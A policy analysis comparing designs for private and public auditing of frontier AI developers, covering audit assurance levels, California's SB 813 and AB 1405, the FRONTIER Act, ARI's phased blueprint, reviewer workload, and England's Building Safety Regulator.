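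At AAL-1, auditors use the model through the developer's interface, switch off some of its safety filters and run their own tests. They might discover that the model can help someone build a biological weapon. But they would have little more than the developer's word on whether it finished its own test of the model before giving staff access to it.

An AAL-2 auditor could look into that question. Auditors at this level see samples of the training and testing logs, read release checklists, interview staff and repeat some of the developer's evaluations. They would probably notice that staff had received the model nine days early, if that model was in the sample and nobody had altered the logs. An AAL-3 auditor has continuing access to the company's systems and safety communications, and might see staff start using the model while the test was still running.

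Only AAL-4 is meant to work even if a developer forges its records. It relies on tamper-evident logs, checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control because they think governments may one day need to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, when they wrote, early pilots had reached AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if someone invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. The strongest claims for private auditing therefore depend on methods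 that auditors have yet to demonstrate.

### The developer's own auditors

The lowest tier can be an internal audit department within the company. The safety team runs the biological test, and the internal auditors check whether the safety team and everyone else followed the procedure.

Internal reviewers might begin by listing every model in the company, including research versions that customers will never see, and comparing the date each one passed its tests with the date an employee or automated system could first use it. They would look for models that were available before they passed and find out who approved the exceptions. They could also trace a few incidents to see whether reports reached the people who were supposed to act, and return three months later to confirm that engineers had made the promised repairs. Few outsiders would have the time to do this across a whole company.

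Internal auditors should report to the board of directors, preferably to a committee of directors who have no management job. If they reported to the head of research, that person could meet a deadline by suppressing a finding that a model was not ready. For similar reasons, the executives they audit should not be able to dismiss them or cut their budget.

Even so, internal auditors are employees, and those who hold shares gain from a successful release, which the board may also want. Brundage and colleagues say that companies "grading their own homework" have a checkered record in other industries. Internal auditors are more useful as the first of several tiers than as a substitute for the rest. They can catch a mistake on the day it happens, and they leave records that an outside auditor can check later.

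### What each argument assumes

Everyone who wants private tiers assumes that private experts are closer to the technology than officials are. Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on this assumption the most, because a government that could build its own regulatory technology would have much less need for a market. They present it mainly as an expectation. Ball similarly predicts that a specialized private body would have a smaller information gap with developers than an agency would. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments have enough expertise and agility to do the work alone, but they put at least as much weight on access, since even experts can't check logs they aren't allowed to see. Internal auditors are closer to the technology than any outsider, but they are also the least independent.

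The proposals also assume that different checkers can specialize. Hadfield and Clark leave decisions about values to the government and technical methods to private firms. Ball imagines one private body for models whose weights are public and another for robotics. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors for subjects such as biosafety and information security. A single agency might find it hard to keep so many kinds of specialists on staff, but it could also hire contractors, so specialization is a weaker argument for several tiers than its supporters suggest.

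Another argument for several tiers is that a second look catches what the first one missed. People outside the debate probably find this argument the most natural, but Hadfield, Clark and Ball make little use of it. In both of their schemes, the government mostly examines the private body and leaves that body to examine the developer. Brundage and colleagues do depend on a second look, because their auditors repeat part of the developer's work. At AAL-4 they also want teams without shared dependencies, to guard against common-cause failure. Internal audit gives the company a second look at its own safety team.

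So evidence for one proposal may not support another. Evidence that private firms are very good at inventing monitoring tools would strengthen the case for regulatory markets, but it wouldn't show that anyone should check a developer twice. If second checks often found serious violations, that would support Brundage and colleagues' proposal and count against a regulatory market in which each developer has only one checker.

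### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that will create a tier of private checkers in California, but neither law requires developers to use them.

SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system, employ people with enough technical expertise, and are independent of the companies they assess. Developers may pay for their own assessments at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, its governance and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency must have a procedure for suspending an IVO or ending its designation.

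The law explicitly states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before it develops or deploys a model. An IVO does not have to offer audits of compliance with state law. The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Earlier drafts were much closer to Ball's plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. In the drafts collected on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first AI version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been an affirmative defense, so a developer that was sued could have avoided liability by proving it was certified. The next version only created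 a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Legislators later removed the legal protection entirely and proposed a state commission to designate the IVOs, then removed the commission too.

Under the final text of SB 813, a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The company can tell the court about the audit, but the court doesn't have to treat it as proof of reasonable care. Commentators who call the bill a liability shield are describing a draft that failed. The GovBuddy page makes a similar error, since its summary describes the abandoned commission, which does not appear in the statute printed below it.

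The legislature also narrowed what the audits cover. In a draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, a covered audit could test either compliance with state law or performance under an "advanced safety standard". The second option would have brought the audits closer to adequacy checks. The enacted definition covers only the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

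The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the people who sell such audits. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on auditors must register before they offer or conduct a covered audit. Designation as an IVO is an optional, additional mark of expertise.

AB 1405 is more precise than SB 813 about how auditors must work. An auditor's report must cover whether the developer followed its own safety standards, if those fall within the scope of the audit, and must list any gaps in the evidence or access. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not assess a system they helped design, and nobody taking part in an audit may negotiate for a job with the developer during it. If an auditor breaks these rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case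 to the attorney general.

Under these rules, a registered auditor could check whether a large frontier developer ran the promised biological test when it said it would, because California already requires such developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, so the bill itself would not bring a bad report to a regulator's attention. The developer would still have to fix the problem to stay within the law.

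Some people see the two laws as a starting point. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she expects a system with "more required or expected audits" to follow. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally. The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, would combine public and private checks.

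### Other states and voluntary promises

SB 813 is probably not the first law of its kind in the country, though McNerney's office says it is. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that Virginia's governor approved a bill on IVOs, HB 797, in April 2026, due to take effect on 1 July. Connecticut also has an IVO pilot. Illinois has taken a firmer approach in SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028 and so reaches developers that would never volunteer for them.

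At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord, which a company could ignore without breaking any law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These would form two tiers of review, one inside the company and one outside, with a committee of directors to receive the findings.

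Developers have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company for an extended period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this commitment in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could attend the meeting where managers decide to give staff a model early, much like the public supervisor Wills describes, but could not order the managers to wait.

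How much the evaluators add will depend on their terms. If they can look at any system, speak to anyone and publish what they find, their work could resemble an AAL-3 audit, although Brundage and colleagues also want audits at that level to be funded by someone other than the developer. If the company controls their access and can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluators may still improve its safety work, but outsiders will have little reason to be reassured when they report no problems.

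### Do more tiers mean more scrutiny?

Critics can object that several tiers of review add cost and paperwork without adding scrutiny of the developer, because the outside auditor may review only the internal auditor's report and the official may simply file both auditors' reports. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

Audit fees are a minor problem for the largest developers. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.1% of it on a $1 million AAL-2 audit. A startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 6% of it on even the cheapest AAL-1 audit, which is a good reason to limit compulsory audits to frontier developers. The public cost is also modest. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of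 California's auditor scheme to cost the state between $5 million and $10 million a year. Staff time may matter more to developers, because the engineers who can explain a test log to an auditor are often also needed to run the next test.

How much scrutiny the money buys depends on which records each tier examines. Suppose a developer gives its staff 20 new models in a year, and its internal auditors check the dates for all of them. In one system, the outside auditor pulls the original logs for five of the 20, and the regulator reads the auditor's report. In another, the outside auditor reads the internal summary, and the regulator reads the outside auditor's summary. Both systems produce three sets of documents, but the first involves 25 examinations of original evidence and the second only 20, all by the developer's own employees. The objection is correct about the second system, and a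 legislature could avoid that problem by stating which original records each tier must examine.

An extra tier can also add scrutiny by checking something the other tiers don't. Internal auditors could check that the biological test happened on time, outside specialists could judge whether its questions would reveal a dangerous ability, and officials with security clearances could compare the results with what they know about real weapons programs.

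By this measure, an AAL-1 audit adds scrutiny of the model, because the auditors run their own tests. But it adds very little scrutiny of whether the developer kept its promises about dates and procedures, because the auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. Another weakness of voluntary audits is that the developers most willing to pay for one are probably those that expect to pass.

Efforts to reduce paperwork can also reduce scrutiny. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits and reports that a company prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. This would spare developers from answering the same questions twice, which makes sense if the first audit was thorough. But if Illinois and California both relied on one audit of the biological test, and the auditor never opened the access log, the developer would satisfy both states even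 though no one outside the company had checked the dates.

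## Two mixed designs compared: the FRONTIER Act and the ARI blueprint

Unlike California's new laws, two proposals for federal law from the summer of 2026 would require outside checks and divide the work between a central authority and private firms. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House on 23 July. ARI published its blueprint in August.

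The FRONTIER Act and the ARI blueprint differ most in what they hand over to private firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, private firms would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are good enough and whether developers follow them. The ARI blueprint would never let private firms judge whether a framework is good enough. It would eventually let them check compliance, but only with the government still doing part of that work.

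The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), reports that the draft included IVOs, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state AI laws. The July bill kept the IVOs and incident reports but dropped the whistleblower protections, and its limit on state laws has no end date.

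### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts these companies into groups by size, and each larger group has all the duties of the smaller groups plus additional ones.

| Size | Revenue over the past three years | AI development spending over the same period | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
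| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; summarize the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on an advanced model and sold nothing would therefore need no framework, auditor or IVO. ARI's blueprint would cover that laboratory, because it sets the same computing-power threshold but its only financial test is whether the company spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government could raise the Act's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

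### The tiers in the bill

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. It would have to report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would pay for the audit but could not tie the fee to the result, and neither company could have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

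The auditor doesn't need a license. It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier safety, but the developer decides which firms qualify. The bill gives no public body the job of approving auditors or inspecting their work. The bill is also unclear about how much of the audit report officials would see. One clause has the developer send them the redacted version, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions.

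A very large developer needs an IVO as well as the yearly auditor. IVOs do need a license, which they would get from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will decide what a developer has to fix. The Under Secretary can grant the license only if every element of the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry. This resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, except that an IVO can only recommend corrections, not impose penalties.

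The IVO has to decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

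Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the IVO puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails at 3%, for an expected loss of $30 billion. Nobody can measure such a chance well enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer chooses which of them to hire. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might narrow the disagreement. Even so, a private firm would be deciding how much danger to the public is acceptable, and Hadfield and Clark want to keep that kind of decision with elected governments.

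At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that response is enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and the IVO's finding on whether the developer followed its framework. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to say so in a supplemental report. These duties all cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as public releases.

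The Under Secretary can order a further assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, check that the developer has made promised repairs, or follow up a serious incident. If a different IVO redid the assessment from scratch, this would be a repeat check. If the Under Secretary ordered further assessments for a random sample of reports, they would be back-checks. The bill allows both kinds of check but doesn't require them, and it doesn't say that a different IVO must do the further assessment. Officials can also demand the unredacted report and the material behind it, but the bill gives them no explicit power to examine a developer with their own staff.

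The office that implements the FRONTIER Act might not have many staff. A LessWrong post makes a similar complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in a definition and provides no budget apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether to stop a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can request a hearing within the first ten. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding. A company that defies an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully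 can go to prison for up to ten years. The yearly auditor has no duty to alert the Secretary, even if it finds such a risk.

The top tier is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Each year it would report on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the AI industry. Congress could learn from these reports if two firms had taken over the market. But the GAO would not have to reopen any IVO's assessment or judge how well the Under Secretary supervises the IVOs, so its review is a much weaker check than one that examines the regulator's decisions.

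A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. No one could sue an IVO over such harm if it had only been careless, and a company that lost only money could not recover it even if the IVO had been dishonest. The yearly auditor, which needs no license, would not have this immunity.

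A careless IVO mainly risks losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO verified fall short of the acceptable level, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but was ignored. This strict rule works only if somebody discovers the failure.

### ARI's three phases

The bill doesn't require very large developers to use an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work. If no suitable firm applies, the requirement never takes effect. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for IVOs today and may never be one, so it designed a system that could work without them.

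In phase one, government examiners do all the checking. Some test the models, and a standing team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, examines each developer's safety practices. This is a single-regulator design, although the government could divide the work among several agencies.

In phase two, the government and one accredited IVO, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer. In phase three, the government assigns a second IVO, which takes over most of the government's examinations. Each of five risk areas moves through the phases separately: weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. An area moves forward only when an official certifies that there are enough accredited firms to do the work. Cybersecurity already has many testing companies, so it could reach the second phase years before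 biology.

The government keeps a share of the examinations in every area and every phase. ARI wants federal examiners to stay familiar with the newest models, to be able to reproduce an IVO's work, and to have their own results to compare with the IVOs'. The examiners would also inspect the IVOs continuously, as a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies. The blueprint doesn't say how large the government's share should be. If it did half of the examinations, the government would remain a real second checker, but with 2% it would probably lose the skills that the share is meant to preserve.

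For the adequacy check, the government would write minimum standards for safety frameworks and decide whether each framework meets them. ARI would never delegate this work because these judgments shape the next round of rules, which makes them public policy decisions. Keeping the work in government also makes disagreements between examiners easier to interpret. If two examiners disagree about compliance, one has probably made a mistake, whereas two IVOs under the FRONTIER Act might disagree only because one is more worried about catastrophe.

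The disadvantage is that the government has to hire people who can judge the frameworks in all five areas, at government salaries. If it can't, ARI's system would fail in phase one, before any private firm could help. The FRONTIER Act depends less on officials' expertise from day to day, though the Under Secretary would still need enough to judge whether an IVO's plan is good.

The ARI blueprint is also more specific about funding and conflicts of interest. Developers would pay their examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the IVOs. No IVO could earn more than a set percentage of its revenue from one developer. The blueprint would also require IVOs and government examination teams to rotate, and would restrict moves between examiners and the developers they examine. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of this to future regulations and does not itself include a common fund,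 revenue cap or rotation requirement.

The two proposals differ most on lawsuits. ARI would give IVOs some protection from them while the government examines the same area, partly to help the market get started. IVOs would lose that protection once the public depends on their examinations. ARI argues that nothing could be worse for safety than a thriving market of verifiers who are immune from the consequences of their negligence.

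That is persuasive about carelessness, but liability has limits. An IVO with $20 million in assets cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, and it has nothing to lose beyond its assets and insurance. If insurers refuse to cover it, it may not enter the market at all. A cap on damages would be a compromise between the two texts, and it might deter carelessness without scaring off every applicant.

Under the ARI blueprint, an emergency order could also stay in force for less time without going to court. It would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can last 45 days, and courts can hear only constitutional challenges to it until the Secretary issues a final order.

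### A skipped test

Suppose the developer that promised a biological test before internal use is very large. On 1 March, its researchers start using a model that nobody has tested. An internal summary shows a passing score, but the score belongs to the previous model. The IVO that the developer chose reads the summary but not the test log, and reports no problem on 30 June.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary gets this report on the same day as the developer. Officials could ask for the material behind it or order a new assessment that week, but they would have little reason to if the report found no problems. They must also review the developer's regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which would probably repeat the borrowed score.

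The yearly auditor is the next outsider who has to check compliance. If it reports on 1 November, the violation will have gone unnoticed for eight months. The auditor has the right to see the test log and the access records, and comparing the two would reveal the problem in an afternoon. But the bill doesn't prevent the developer from hiring the same firm as both auditor and IVO, though the Under Secretary's rules might. If the auditor also misses the violation, the IVO has another chance to catch it in its next report, due by the end of December.

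An employee might know about the skipped test much sooner. The bill creates a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, which include the theft of a model, the loss of control over one, and actual catastrophic harm, but a skipped test is none of these. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that employees who use the channel would have no protection against losing their jobs, because the sponsors removed the whistleblower section of the June draft. If the untested model later escaped, the developer would have to report that within 72 hours, and the Under Secretary would have good reason to order a new assessment, but it would be too late to prevent the harm.

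ARI's phase one has no chosen verifier, so the mistake would be the government's. Its standing team might hear about the new model in March and ask for the test result. If the team accepted the summary, no other outsider would be scheduled to check.

In phase two, government examiners check the same developer's work on biology in the same cycle as the IVO. In phase three, the government-assigned IVO does this check instead. ARI doesn't give the length of a cycle, but if it were six months and ended on 30 June, a second examiner would check the work within four months of the violation, half the time it would take under the bill. A marked difference between the two findings would be enough to trigger a review, and the IVO could lose its accreditation if it had acted in bad faith. The FRONTIER Act has no similar rule for an auditor and an IVO that disagree.

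The government's permanent share of examinations helps less with this violation. If officials did 10% of the examinations in phase three, chosen at random, there would be a 90% chance that someone else did any given one. ARI's protection for whistleblowers might help more, since an employee's report of the skipped test could lead directly to an examination.

Examiners in both systems could still miss the violation if they all read the same misleading summary, because neither text specifies which original records they must open. The Under Secretary could name those records in the bill's minimum requirements for IVO assessments.

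Once someone finds the violation, the FRONTIER Act lets the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court counted every day on which staff used the untested model, the maximum on 1 November would be $245 million. ARI leaves the amount of the penalty to Congress but lets only the government impose it.

### Support and prospects

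The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

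The bill's backers include OpenAI and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Purser had concerns about the June draft, but in a release republished by Capitol Releases she called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, while asking for some improvements. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is more critical, objecting to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers and to the limits on state law.

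Those limits would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the limits target. As introduced, the bill would therefore substitute federal audits for the yearly audits Illinois has already enacted. The ARI blueprint would let a federal check satisfy a state requirement only if it covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well, and states could still demand more.

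Trahan has since moved toward ARI's position. On 19 November she released a revised summary of the bill, which would now let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, the new text had still not appeared. It is not clear whether Obernolte will support the change, or whether companies that wanted one national rulebook will still see much benefit in the bill.

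The bill also has competitors. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he would reject any bill that prevents states from going further than the federal rules. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a private draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Anthropic's draft also requires regular outside reviews and a 72-hour warning of imminent danger, but the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model.

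Even under the new Democratic majorities, a law would normally need President Trump's signature. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. The FRONTIER Act may be easier for him to accept than the ARI blueprint, because private firms would do most of the checking, while ARI's design would require a large team of federal examiners from the first day.

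## Workload: can one body keep up, and can private checkers?

Federal examiners and private verifiers can each finish only so many examinations in a month. When they fall behind, a developer that needs approval has to wait, and a violation at a developer that doesn't need approval can go on longer. Serious delays begin even before an office has more work than it can do.

### How delays grow

Suppose an office can complete ten reviews a month. The simplest formula from the mathematics of queues gives the average time between a case's arrival and the decision:

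average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With eight arrivals a month, the delay is 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. With 9.5 arrivals, it is two months, so increasing the workload by about a fifth quadruples the delay.

| New cases a month | Average time to a decision | Average number in progress | Cases that take more than two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a month | 4 | 2% |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 14% |
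| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 37% |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 | 82% |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

Delays build up because several cases may arrive in one week and none in the next, and some take far longer than others. Reviewers who run out of work in a quiet week can't save the spare hours for a busy one. An office with eight arrivals a month has room for two extra reviews, so it soon recovers from a rush. With 9.5 arrivals, it has room for only half a review, and a rush can delay everyone for months. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary widely and that one team takes the cases in order. Real offices differ, but delays rise steeply near full capacity in almost any queue with uneven arrivals.

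The last column matters when the law sets a deadline. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA at most about two months to review a model and let the developer deploy it if the agency ran out of time. If eight models arrived each month, developers would deploy about one in 50 before the agency finished its review. If 9.5 arrived, they would deploy more than one in three. A legislature that funds just enough reviewers for the expected number of models could therefore leave many unchecked.

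Suppose private verifiers examine the developers first, and the office fully re-examines one case in five and only reads the reports on the rest. If reading a report takes a tenth as long as a full review, the average case takes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28 times as long as a full review. The office could then handle about 35 cases a month, and with 9.5 cases arriving a month, the average delay would fall from two months to a day or two. If reading a report took half as long as a full review, the office could handle fewer than 17 cases a month.

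The office saves this time because the verifiers do 9.5 full examinations a month, and the office repeats about two of them. The two together do more work than the office would have done alone. If the verifiers can also complete only ten examinations a month, the same two-month delay occurs at the verifiers instead. Adding a tier solves a workload problem only if it brings in people whom the regulator could not have hired.

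### Who is available to check AI developers

The public bodies that might do this work started small. In May 2024 the European Commission announced that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff in five units, only one of which was for AI safety. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These figures reflect governments' initial plans, not what the three bodies can do today. The British and American governments created their institutes to test models and give technical advice, so checking compliance with a law would add to the institutes' work.

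The supply of private evaluators is also limited. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges for AI auditing is to expand this supply quickly without lowering its quality. They propose a program to accredit auditors, with separate endorsements for specialties. When developers give outsiders access to confidential information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so it is hard to tell how much an evaluator examined. California's register of AI auditors, which would provide a rough count, does not open until January 2029.

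Demand for auditors could grow quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an audit at AAL-2, the level at which auditors sample a developer's internal records, takes eight specialists four months. A team could do three a year, so auditing ten developers yearly would take about 27 specialists. If all ten were large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, each would also need two IVO reports a year. If each report took as much work as an audit, the total would rise to 80 specialists, whom developers and government institutes would also be trying to hire.

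Gottheimer doubts that outside testers have enough capacity, ARI expects the government to run short first, and both could be right.

### England's Building Safety Regulator

England has replaced competing checkers with a single public body in one part of its construction industry, and the results show how a workload problem develops.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people. At the time, developers could choose either a local authority or a private company to check their building work. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up to consider the Grenfell inquiry's findings, says that private inspectors had a commercial reason to win and keep clients, and that competition gave local authorities a similar conflict of interest. The inquiry also criticized the conflict within the borough council, which led large building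 projects and also checked them.

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. For residential buildings at least 18 meters or seven storeys high, the Act removed the choice of checker and gave the job to a new Building Safety Regulator. The regulator became the building control authority for these buildings in October 2023, according to the FPA's *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings*. It must approve the design before work begins (gateway 2) and the finished work before anyone can move in (gateway 3). Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026) gives the legal time limits as 12 weeks for new buildings and eight for work on existing ones.

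The regulator missed these limits by a wide margin. In December 2025, a House of Lords committee reported repeated complaints that decisions took more than nine months (Tuahene, 2025). In August 2025, the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and the approval rate was 39% (Housing Today, 2026).

Many of the rejected designs had serious faults. In Apps's interview *‘Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us’*, the regulator's deputy director described applications that did not show the foundations would hold up the building. In others, the applicant's own analysis showed that the smoke control system would send smoke into the escape routes. Some applicants wanted to replace dangerous cladding but could not show the new material was any less combustible. Approving these designs on time would have been worse than rejecting them late. But the delays also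 held up sound proposals to remove dangerous cladding from buildings where people were still living.

### Why the regulator fell behind

Two of the regulator's officials explained the delays to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in September 2025 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). They had planned the service on hundreds of untested assumptions, many of which underestimated the work. More applications arrived than they expected, fewer complied with the rules, and each took longer to assess.

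The regulator also depended on other organizations. For each application, one of its staff led a team that might include a building inspector, a fire specialist and others, borrowed from three or four bodies with their own priorities and computer systems. Just assembling the team took six weeks. Much of the delay came from coordination, and a design with several tiers could have the same problem.

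In early 2024 two private providers stopped offering building control, and responsibility for 50 of their projects, including some finished buildings, passed by law to the regulator. The regulator received none of the providers' information or assessments, so officials had to start again on buildings that were nearly ready for residents. A regulator of AI developers could face the same problem if a verifier closed without handing over its test logs. The regulator would need spare staff and a rule requiring verifiers to hand over their files.

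Applicants caused part of the delay. The regulator turned away about 40% of applications at the first check, which only looks for missing documents, and rejected about another 30% after assessing them. One applicant wrote that the design complied with the building regulations and that this was all the regulator needed to know. The first check once took 16 or 17 weeks, but by September 2025 it took no more than five working days.

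The officials said they could have met more deadlines by rejecting weak applications immediately. Instead, they asked for missing information several times, and each exchange could add a month or more. Legislators can therefore misjudge a checker if they look only at whether it meets its deadlines. An AI regulator with 30 days for each review could meet every deadline by rejecting incomplete files or asking fewer questions.

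### What the reforms achieved

Hiring helped, but slowly, because the regulator took about six months to recruit someone and that person's work took another three to show up in the figures. By August 2025 the regulator was making 209 decisions a month, up from around 50 a year earlier.

That month it also began to handle new applications for new buildings through an in-house innovation unit, which did not need to borrow a team each time. It sent other applications in batches to outside experts, according to Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* (2025). The government later separated the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive, making it a stand-alone agency, and allocated £70 million to address the shortage of building safety staff. Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026) reports more than 700 decisions in the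 last quarter of 2025, compared with just over 200 in the first.

The innovation unit's first approvals took around three months each, close to the legal limit. By late February 2026, its median was 18 weeks across 11 approvals, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026). The median for all new buildings was 22 weeks that spring. A new queue often looks fast at first because the easy cases finish before the hard ones. The backlog of older cases fell from 60 to three in under three months, partly because the regulator had moved 18 cases to a new "complex" category.

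The Building Safety Regulator's latest figures, in *Building control approval application data* (2026), cover the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The table compares them with those for the quarter to 28 June, from an earlier release (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time, April to June | Median time, to 1 November | Approval rate, to 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
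| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks | 95% |
| External repairs, such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 32 weeks | 93% |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 28 weeks | 30 weeks | 91% |

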